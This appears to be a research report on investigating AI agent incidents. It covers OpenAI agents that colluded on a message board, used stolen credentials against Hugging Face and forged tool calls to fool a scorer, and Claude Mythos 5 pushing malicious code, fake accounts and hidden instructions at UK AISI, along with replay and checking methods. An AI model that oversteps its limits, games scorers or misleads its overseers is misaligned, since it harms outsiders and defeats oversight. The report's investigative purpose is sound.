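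*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, published by Fortune in October, reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. That number depends on what OpenAI chose to disclose as well as what its searches found. In August the wiki edits were missing from the public record even though OpenAI had already found them, so better searching would not have added them to the list.

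## Checking the work of AI analysts

People have to check an analysis agent's findings, and checking a claim takes longer than reading it. The checker has to open the transcript, find the passage and read enough around it to understand the context. If each of the thousand or more pages written by the analysis agents at OpenAI contained three factual claims, and each claim took five minutes to check, the work would take at least 250 hours, or 83 hours for each of the three investigators.

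The material was also hard to follow, because agents wrote to one another in long strings of capitals and abbreviations. In a message about altered tool calls, one agent asked another to explore a way to "bind forge" to some effect. Wijk and colleagues published the message without knowing what that meant. The analysis agents' own reports were often confusing too. The investigators spot-checked what they could but acknowledge that they had to defer to these agents "to a substantial extent".

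Checking a random sample of claims is faster, but it only estimates the overall error rate. Suppose the investigators check 100 of the 3,000 claims and find five wrong. The 95% interval for the error rate is 2% to 11%, so between 65 and 335 claims are probably false, and the investigators have identified only five of them. They would still have to check every claim they meant to publish.

### Errors in the Hugging Face investigation

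Some of the analysis agents' errors were plainly factual. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a graph, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up several differences between two sets of transcripts. Checking the transcripts would have exposed the invented differences, but missing data is harder to notice because there is no false statement to check. The simplest safeguard is to count the transcripts behind a graph and compare the total with the number that should be there.

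Other errors arose when a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages into 56 kinds of work. It did not reliably distinguish attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two groups in their graphs. They did this analysis at the last minute and had no chance to check how much surrounding text Terra had received with each message.

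The agents also judged importance poorly, and their reports often failed to highlight the main findings. This matters most when a graph depends on such judgements. To show which messages had changed what agents did, GPT-5.6 Sol rated each reading of a message from 1 to 5, and the investigators weighted each reading by the square of its rating. A reading rated 5 counts 25 times as much as one rated 1, and mistakenly rating a reading 4 instead of 3 raises its weight by 78%. The investigators also published unweighted versions of these graphs, so readers can see how much the ratings affect the results.

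The most troubling error was that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to open a malicious pull request (a proposed change to a code repository) against a private Hugging Face project, describing the change as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive.

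The investigators then had another analysis agent review the episode. It replied that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, because the agent under investigation had approval from others on the message board and might also have had the repository owner's approval. This second reading was more misleading than the first, because the others on the board had no authority over Hugging Face's code and the credentials were stolen.

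Checking quotations would not have exposed this error, since a write-up can quote accurately and still omit the main point. It may help to ask first for a list of the agent's actions without its reasons, and to have a person judge that list before reading the agent's explanation.

Wijk and colleagues worried that the analysis agents had slanted many of the anecdotes in the same way, making the attackers' reasoning look too innocent and their teamwork too impressive. Changing the agents' instructions helped somewhat. The researchers believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

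### Using a model to investigate itself

GPT-5.6 Sol had run about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators also considered whether it might mislead them on purpose, and said they could not rule this out. They noticed no specific lie but were not confident they would have detected one. Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and the investigators feared that reading about this cooperation might make it more likely to collude again.

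The transcripts also contained messages written to persuade AI models. Some agents acted as recruiters, urging others to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group. An analysis agent reading the transcripts would see the same appeals.

Critics objected to using a model that took part in the incident to analyse it. One argued that the method might be acceptable with current models but would fail completely if models were scheming together, which is when an investigation would matter most. Another pointed out that even if the model did not lie, a slight bias in favour of cooperating agents would distort the results. The pull request makes the second objection hard to dismiss.

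Some findings by AI models are easier to check than others. A person can confirm a reported altered tool call by opening the transcript. When a model reports that it found nothing, there is no particular passage to check, so the investigators must trust that it searched properly and reported honestly. Two of the most reassuring conclusions about the Hugging Face incident are of this kind, namely that agents very rarely reasoned about evading detection by humans and that they did not tamper with their transcripts subtly or on a large scale.

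The first conclusion had some outside support, though it came from OpenAI, the company whose agents were under investigation. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and its monitors for severe deception had found nothing notable in the transcripts scanned by then.

Critics also asked whether the investigators could have used Anthropic's Claude or an open-weight model instead. OpenAI would probably have been reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own machines. At 10,000 tokens a second, that model could have read a sample of 50 transcripts of 3 million tokens each in a little over four hours. If it had found much more deception in those 50 than Sol had, the investigators would have known to distrust Sol's negative findings.

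### Measured accuracy

Test results for AI analysts vary widely by task. Blackard (2026) points out in *From Alert to Evidence* that many AI tools summarise security alerts, but an investigation usually requires more than a static summary.

Summaries are the easiest case, and early models made many mistakes even with them. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with 18 Google security analysts and 50 past incidents. Fifteen of the analysts made 211 comparisons between a summary by a colleague and one by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024. They preferred the human summary 61% of the time, and found that the AI summary left out important details in 35% of the comparisons and contained factual errors in 42%. When analysts wrote summaries with AI help, two other analysts preferred the results to the original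 human summaries in 77% of cases and preferred the originals in 11%.

These error rates are out of date, but the experiment shows that human checking works well when analysts can compare a draft with all the evidence. The analysts needed a median of about three minutes to read an incident's file and write or correct its summary. Nobody can compare a draft with all the evidence in a transcript of several million tokens.

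AI analysts also tend to accept false alarms. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 cases based on real incidents. The agent recognised 97.1% of the true incidents but rejected only 73.4% of the false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 alerts were real, an agent with those rates would pass on 97 real incidents and 239 false alarms.

Reconstructing a whole attack is much harder. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 56 simulated attacks from published reports and hid them among 16.4 million log records, of which fewer than 0.07% belonged to an attack. In the main tests, which used ten of the attacks, eleven models on average retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could prove, but cited enough in their final reports to establish only 25.0%.

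The individual findings also changed much more than the average. When the models had logs from individual computers but not from the network, the share of actions their citations established fell by only 1.6 percentage points. But they failed to establish 35.5% of the actions they had established with the full logs, even though the remaining logs could still prove them. They established other actions instead. Two investigations can therefore look equally complete but miss different parts of the attack.

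Models do worst at finding the decisive step, meaning the earliest uncorrected error that led to a failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites results of 25.5% and 8.8% on the two sets of logs in Who&When, the 2025 benchmark that introduced the task. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, had people mark the decisive step in each, and tested six methods using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

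| | Responsible role | Exact step | Within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing method | 27.5% | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| New method by Zhang and colleagues | 51.1% | 24.1% | 37.4% |
| Agreement between pairs of people | 66.1% | 40.3% | 50.3% |

The last row measures agreement, not accuracy, and covers only runs that more than one person had marked. A stronger model might also do better than this one. People chose the same step less than half the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites other researchers who argue that a single decisive step often cannot be defined. In the attack on Hugging Face, the decisive step could be the discovery of working credentials, the first malicious dataset or something earlier. An investigator can instead list the main steps and how they connect,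 which avoids singling out one step when the evidence may not support it.

*Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026) describes a similar weakness at Anthropic, where Palcuie is a reliability engineer. He found that models were superhuman at observing logs but still prone to mistaking correlation for causation. Wijk and colleagues also cite METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which had already found that agents' judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human experts.

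### A checking procedure

Investigators can combine several checks, roughly in this order:

1. Require the analysis agent to cite the log entries behind every claim, and have a script confirm that each entry exists and contains any quoted words.
2. Label a random sample of transcripts by hand, without seeing the model's answers.
3. Compare the labels with the model's answers to measure false positives and misses, and correct the model's counts.
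4. Give the same passages to a second reader that has not seen the first one's conclusions, preferably a model from another developer.
5. Plant test cases in the transcripts and count how many the model finds.
6. Have a person read the original passages behind each claim that will be published.

The first check takes little effort and would catch many fabrications, but it works only if the records link each claim to its source. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using saved logs of agents doing simulated banking tasks. In one log, an agent pays a bill and gives its source only as "in-3". A reader can guess that this label means the bill, but needs a table matching labels to records to confirm it.

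Yun and colleagues gave two models 64 such cases. Without the table, one of them, Anthropic's Sonnet, named a source it could not have known in 26 of the 28 cases where the table was needed. Its guess was right in 22 of those 26. An evaluator who looked only at correct answers would have rated the model highly and trusted it on the next case, where the guess might be wrong. With the table, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported. The researchers also gave credit for saying that the evidence was insufficient, and investigators should explicitly allow that answer.

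One citation per claim is often too few. Wang and colleagues found that 70.1% of the attack actions that could be proven from the full logs needed at least two records. For example, one record may show that process 4312 created a file, while another is needed to identify the program that process was running. A script can confirm that both records exist, but someone still has to judge whether together they support the claim.

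### Correcting a count for classifier error

Suppose a classifier marks 260 of 1,300 transcripts, or 20%, as showing some behaviour. The investigators then label 200 randomly chosen transcripts by hand, with these invented results:

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the classifier | 24 | 17 | 41 |
| Not marked | 6 | 153 | 159 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

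The classifier found 24 of the 30 real cases, so its sensitivity, *s*, is 80%. It wrongly marked 17 of the other 170, so its false-positive rate, *f*, is 10%. (Statisticians often use specificity instead, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate.) If *p* is the true share of transcripts with the behaviour, the share that the classifier marks, *m*, consists of correct marks and false ones:

*m* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

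Solving for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to AI models used as graders:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*) = (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 14.3%

The corrected count is 186 transcripts, so the raw count of 260 was 40% too high. But the correction is only as accurate as the estimates of *s* and *f*, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) warns that correcting the count does not remove the uncertainty in the hand-labelled sample. The approximate 95% interval here is 105 to 267 transcripts, which includes the raw count.

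The same 200 labels allow a more precise estimate. In the sample, 24 of the 41 marked transcripts had the behaviour, as did six of the 159 unmarked ones. Applying these shares to the full set gives 260 × 24/41 + 1,040 × 6/159, or about 191 transcripts, with an interval of roughly 140 to 240. This works because the sample was drawn at random from the transcripts the investigators wanted to count.

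Rogan and Gladen's formula is more useful when the labels come from another set, where the behaviour may be more or less common. It then works only if the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both sets. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains how this condition can fail if the harder cases are also the ones that count most, and recommends measuring errors on a sample drawn the same way as the data. In the Hugging Face case, error rates from the first 285 transcripts might not have applied to the later 1,300, because OpenAI had selected the first set for signs of intrusion.

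Neither calculation works well for very rare behaviour. In the earlier example of agents considering whether to alert a human, the classifier marked 30 of 1,300 transcripts. With a false-positive rate of 2%, Rogan and Gladen's formula gives about five real cases. If the rate were actually 2.4%, the formula would give a negative number. Distinguishing the two rates would take about 4,700 hand-labelled transcripts, more than three times as many as there are, so it is much easier to read all 30 marked transcripts.

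### Second readings

Agreement between two runs of the same model is weak evidence that they are right, because both may miss nearly the same cases. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of cases would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were unrelated, but two runs of the same model may together miss nearly 20%. Even different models can make the same plausible guess when a link is missing from the records.

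A model from another developer is more likely to make different mistakes from the AI analyst's. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, compared how well models grade agents' actions. It recommends panels of three models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which cost $0.34 to $0.89 per grade. At those prices, grading 1,000 flagged passages would cost $340 to $890, though long passages would cost more. People can first read the passages on which the panel disagrees.

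The second reader should not see the first reader's conclusion. If it does, it may accept or argue with that conclusion, as happened with the pull request, instead of judging the original evidence. The same applies to people who label transcripts by hand. The people who marked logs for Zhang and colleagues often disagreed, so a single person's labels are a poor standard for measuring a model. Two people can label the sample separately and then settle their differences by going back to the transcripts. If many differences remain, the definition of the behaviour probably needs rewriting.

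### Planted test cases

A planted test case is a known example of the target behaviour, which investigators insert into a copy of the transcripts before running a sweep. Planting is especially useful for rare behaviour, because even a large random sample may contain no real examples to measure how many the sweep misses. If a sweep finds all 20 planted cases, the Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from 84% to 100%.

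That figure may be too optimistic, since planted errors can be much easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a tool to locate the decisive step in agent logs. It chose the right step 90.86% of the time when researchers had inserted the error, but only 27.06% of the time for natural failures. The natural logs were also longer, at about 27 steps each compared with six, so planting explains only part of the gap.

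Surface clues probably explain some of it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined three benchmarks, including the one with inserted errors that Duan and colleagues used. On each, simple predictors that never compared one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1. An inserted error may stand out by its wording or position, so a model can spot it without understanding what went wrong.

Investigators can make planted cases more realistic by copying real passages from other incidents and adjusting names and times to fit. They can also test with real cases that someone found another way. The sweep for altered tool calls at OpenAI failed such a test when it missed the alteration by the agent that had started the message board.

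Planted cases can also reveal favouritism. Investigators could insert the same misconduct into two sets of transcripts, one labelled as the analysing model's own work and the other as that of a different developer's model. If the model reported the misconduct less often in the first set, they would have evidence that it favours its own work. A good score would not prove that the model was honest, because it could recognise the planted cases and report all of them while concealing real ones.

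## Establishing why the agents acted as they did

After checking their account of what the agents did, investigators still need to know whether agents would do it again and what would stop them. Both depend on motive, meaning the goal that explains an agent's choices, whether or not it has anything like human desires. If OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal answers, protecting the answers better might prevent a repeat. If they wanted to learn how to fool a scorer, removing the impossible tasks that led them to look for ways to cheat would probably help more. If an agent attacks a real person believing the person is fictional, clearer information might be enough, unless the belief is only an excuse.

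Investigators infer agents' motives from the reasoning the agents wrote, the pattern of their actions, and replays, in which investigators restart a run under changed conditions and see whether the agent behaves differently.

METR described what such an investigation should ask in a post of July 2026. As Wijk and colleagues explain, their agreement with OpenAI covered close equivalents of six of its questions:

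- Which models took part, and were they meant for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were the key actions, and in what order?
- What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did the agents try to conceal what they did?
- Did they work together, and how?

OpenAI asked for a seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out three topics from METR's post: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. These topics bear most directly on whether the behaviour will happen again, but transcripts of a single incident can't settle them.

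### What the agents wrote about Hugging Face

Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that the agents were seeking the test's solutions. To check this against the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues had analysis agents read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several motives.

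| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents mentioned both the scorer and solutions or other runs, so these counts do little to distinguish the two explanations. The case against the view that the agents were trying to steal answers rests more on the analysis agent's judgement of each agent's main motive. It chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other runs for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these judgements carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want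 the record of another run either to get the answer or to see how the scorer had treated it.

The agents that joined in one hour may also have had different motives from those that started the attack. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have begun two days earlier, when the agent that had created the message board found a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. Many agents had no definite plan. The first agent to run commands on a Hugging Face server hoped that old logs would contain something new and that its work would help other agents.

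### Comparing the reasoning with the actions

The agents' actions support the scorer explanation more firmly. They could already calculate the flag for any task, yet some warned newcomers not to look at it, for fear of disqualification. Agents that mainly wanted answers would have had little reason to avoid them.

Actions are particularly good evidence of an agent's motives when the agent could lose something by taking them. Some agents wrote that they wanted to help the others, which is easy to claim, but several also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances. One volunteered to try to force a reset of its virtual computer, and its transcript ends right after the attempt. Sometimes, though, an agent had little to lose. Another agreed to end its run early after reasoning that its own prospects might already be "near zero". The actions also don't show where the willingness to help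 came from. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate with one another in certain cases, but the investigators could not look into this further.

The agents' reasoning and actions together also make it unlikely that they misunderstood what they were allowed to do. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues often found agents acknowledging that the attack went beyond their task, and found none that had concluded it was allowed. One agent carried on because the task was impossible and "peers [were] doing it". Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. An agent on the hijacked rented machine found that it could send email and asked the board whether to write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first apparently dropped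 it. Because the agents already knew that they were breaking the rules, clearer instructions might have made little difference.

### When a chain of thought can be trusted

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what led the model to act. A model can leave out a reason that influenced it, or write down one that did not. Investigators cannot tell from the text alone whether the reasoning is faithful, but some circumstances make it more likely to be.

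An agent's reasoning is better evidence of why it acted if the agent has no motive to disguise it. The agents in the Hugging Face case worked hard to falsify their recorded actions but showed no interest in altering their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. Wijk and colleagues were not sure why, but suggested it might be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so its models may never have learned to account for a scorer reading them. A model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning could learn to produce such reasoning regardless of what it then did.

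An agent's written reasoning is also more credible when it counts against the agent. An agent has no obvious reason to write falsely that it is breaking the rules. But a claim that its target is fictional removes an objection to what it is about to do, so investigators need to check that claim against the evidence the agent had. This was the central problem in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

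### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the institute's research systems during a routine test, according to its *Incident Report*. The institute had been asking models to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

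In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target might use. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

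In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if the institute had invented them for the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, at the time of its August disclosure, the institute did not yet know when the model had understood that its actions were real. If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake, correcting it should have stopped the attack. The institute could test this because the model was still available.

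### How a replay works

In a replay, investigators restart a model from a saved point in its run. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a moment shortly before the decision, and recover the text the model could see at that point.
2. Restart the model many times from there without changing anything, and count how often it makes the same decision.
3. Change one fact in the text, restart the model as many times again, and count again.
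4. Compare the two rates.

Investigators need to repeat the runs because a model chooses its words partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. They also need a simulator, usually another model, to make up realistic results for the agent's tool calls. The agent can then continue the simulated attack without any command running on a real machine.

Suppose, in an invented case, that an agent attacks in 20 of 25 unchanged runs and in 8 of 25 runs after investigators add that the target is a real company. The rates are 80% and 32%, a difference of 48 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for the difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* runs each, is:

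(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*)

Here the margin is 24 points, so the added fact lowered the rate by 24 to 72 points. If the agent had still attacked in 17 of the 25 changed runs, the difference would be 12 points with the same margin, which is consistent with no effect. Narrowing the margin to 12 points would take about 100 runs of each kind.

### The institute's replays

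*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's experiments, which used a compaction summary as the saved point. When a long run nears the limit of the context window, the software has the model summarise its work so far and continue from the summary. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced words such as "persona" and "sim", which wrongly presented real people as simulated, and then added between 0 and 16 clarifications. These indicated in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet.

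The team ran 25 replays of up to 50 turns at each of nine levels (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 clarifications), for a total of 225 per model. Another model then judged whether each run had continued the attack, counting preparation as continuing. In separate runs, the researchers restarted the model from the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs (Wilson interval for the true rate: 87% to 100%). When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only three of 25 runs (4% to 30%).

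Järviniemi and colleagues stress that even the explicit ban sometimes failed. But it cut the share of runs with an attack from 100% to 12%, while 16 clarifications about the same facts had no visible effect. This suggests that people running such tests should state the limits outright and not expect a model to infer them from the facts. Attacks in 12% of runs are still far too many, so instructions cannot replace containment. The ban might work better in the instructions at the start of a run, where operators normally put such rules. In the replay it appeared in a summary that also contained the model's own attack plan, and in at least one of the three failures the model reasoned about the contradiction.

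The experiment varied the amount of information by combining clarifications at random, so it was not designed to isolate the effect of any single fact. This matters little for Mythos 5, because none of the clarifications changed its behaviour. If another model's behaviour did change, investigators would need more replays to find out which fact caused the change.

### Whether the model "knew"

The replays do not quite establish that Mythos 5 knew it was harming a real person and went ahead anyway, because a direct question makes the model consider something it may not have considered while working. Many attacking runs contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The share with any such reasoning ranged from 11% to 57% across the models tested.

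The result also depends on the question. Mythos 5 and five other models often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the six showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Anthropic's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, an operator might get some protection by pausing an agent before a risky step and asking it whether the step would hurt anyone. The timing would matter, because Mythos 5's answers changed during the runs. When the researchers questioned it after every turn of the 25 runs with 16 clarifications, it claimed more often in later turns that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support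 this.

### Motivated reasoning

The researchers' main explanation is "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish its task instead of weighing the evidence fairly. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In the most common, the model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Mythos 5 also counted the project's fit with the theme of the exercise as evidence, even though it had searched for projects that fit. It sometimes cited dates in 2026 as evidence that the environment was fake, when the year was 2026.

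Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them well. All the invalid arguments the researchers found also supported the conclusion that the attack was permissible.

The researchers suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a model complete its tasks, but they concede that their evidence is indirect because they had no details of how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. They counted invalid arguments in the model's answers to questions, and had made only a preliminary check that its chain of thought showed the same pattern. A more innocent explanation is that the model had met so many simulations in training that it expected one everywhere. This would also skew its errors in one direction, but it would not easily explain why the model became more convinced as the attack went on.

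Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found the same bias in Mythos 5's reasoning during the company's own incidents.

### Other models and other scenarios

The institute built 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the July attack was a freak event. In each scenario, a model had a permitted target and had already failed to break into it. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and classified the main reason models gave when they held back.

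| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
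| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Knowing why agents acted as they did helps to interpret their attempt rates. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both made no attempts, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked too difficult. It might attempt the attack in an easier setting, or a more capable successor might carry it out. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it ran out of context window in 153 of its 200 runs.

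### Where the two analyses differ

Anthropic and the institute both published their analyses on 23 October. The institute's replays concentrated on the most serious run, while Anthropic examined that run closely and also covered the other eight. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports the verdict as severe overreach and dishonesty. The two teams shared and discussed findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between separate investigations would be. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

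The organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer Claude models behave better because of improved training or because they notice that they are being tested. AISI says its results cannot settle this. Mythos 5 considered that the task might be a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models suspected this much more often, and models that suspect such a test generally do not attack.

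If training improved the newer models' behavior, the improvement should carry over to real use, but it might not if the models were only responding to signs of a test. Comparing only the runs in which no model mentions a test would help a little, but a model can notice a test without writing that it has. More realistic replays would provide better evidence.

A model's behaviour is also harder to interpret when it suspects a simulation. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true, so its 32% rate may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. The researchers left it out of their main analysis of the July incident for this reason. Yet they advise against dismissing bad behaviour just because a model believed it was in a simulation. Models sometimes make that claim in real use too, and OpenAI found it in 0.76% of its internal traffic. Discarding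 every run that contained the claim would have excluded the July attack.

### When the model has been withdrawn

Investigators could not run any of these experiments on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Replays could have tested three ways of preventing another attack: telling agents that no scorer would read their transcripts, giving them a solvable task, or removing the message board. Investigators could then have counted how many agents still targeted Hugging Face.

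Without the model, investigators can only compare agents that happened to face different conditions. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved dominated the discussion on the board, which suggests that impossible tasks led agents to use the board. But agents with impossible tasks probably also ran for longer, so they had more time to find it. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. The others may have joined because of the new opportunity or because of the calls for help that followed. A replay could separate these explanations by showing an agent the discovery without the calls.

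GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other agents, was still available. Investigators could restart it from a given point in its transcripts and use the saved copy of the board to show it the messages posted by then. The results might not apply to the highly persistent research model.

OpenAI had good reasons to cut off access to the model. Its agents had already escaped one test environment, and an outsider could steal any working copy or an employee could misuse it. But a developer that cannot study the model may train its successor the same way without learning what went wrong.

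Replays like the institute's reduce this conflict because the model produces only text and the simulator invents the results, which makes them much safer than running agents in another sandbox. A developer could keep the model encrypted, decrypt it on machines with no outside connection for an agreed set of replays, and then encrypt it again. Someone could still steal or misuse the model while it was running, so a few people should control access and approve the experiments in advance. For a model that has already attacked a real company, this seems better than deleting it or leaving it available for general research. OpenAI's decision to encrypt the model suggests that it still has a copy and could do this later.

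Investigators need both the model and the text the agent saw before its decision, including the original instructions, tool descriptions and any compaction summaries. If a reset has erased that part of the transcript, they can restart the agent only from an earlier point, and it may never reach the same decision again.

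## What outside investigators may see and publish

Outside investigators without legal powers see only what the developer agrees to show them. The two sides have to settle which questions the investigators may answer and for which dates, what data they receive, and whether they may interview staff or run the model. They also have to agree on computing limits, payment, and what the developer may remove before publication. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI under these terms:

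| Term | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, with everything else out of scope |
| Dates | 26 June to 13 July |
| Time on site | Two days at first, six in the end |
| Data | What OpenAI supplied on request, with no direct access to its systems |
| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Main research model | No access |
| Computing | Free credits for GPT-5.6 Sol, of which they used about $400,000 worth |
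| Payment | None |
| Chains of thought | Unredacted on site, but at most thirty verbatim excerpts in the public report |
| Publication | Free to describe the broad scope and terms; OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

### Dates and questions

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation would cover. It told the investigators that a model had first gained administrator rights over the package store on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts and Hugging Face's account supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. Almost everything the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI began stopping the tests 69 days after the first message between agents on 12 May. The agreed dates covered 18 of those days, and the data covered about seven.

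The cut-off at 13 July most limited what the investigators could conclude about whether agents had concealed their actions. The finding that no agent had managed to erase old transcript entries covers only the days when erasing them was hard. In the following days, agents had more control over OpenAI's infrastructure and may have found it easier. The investigators' copy of the message board ran to 19 July, but they ended their graphs at 13 July because later activity was out of scope.

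OpenAI's 37-page report covers the period from before the attack to the days after it, whereas the 91-page outside report concentrates on one week (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Confirming the claims in OpenAI's report was out of scope for Wijk and colleagues. Readers can compare the two accounts closely only for that week, and they depend on OpenAI for the rest of the incident.

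The list of questions also kept the investigators from assessing OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. They could look for other victims that agents had hacked on the way to Hugging Face, but could not discuss any that agents had hacked for other reasons, so their silence about such victims is not evidence that there were none.

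OpenAI had added the question of whether the test contributed to the behaviour. The investigators concluded that it did, and cited an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw. Training was out of scope, so readers get a fairly full account of the faults in a test OpenAI had adopted but learn very little about the training it had designed. The scope also excluded whether the research model had influenced OpenAI's public models indirectly, for example by generating training data for them.

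### Data, staff and computing

The investigators had to request data, so they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves to find out why a large share of the agents stopped at once around the start of 12 July. The agents that stopped included every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified. Many came from two batches with different starting times, which suggests a common outside cause, but Wijk and colleagues did not know what it was. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply afterwards, so if a fault or a routine shutdown stopped the agents, the attack faded partly by luck. With direct access to infrastructure logs, the investigators could have checked for a fault or shutdown.

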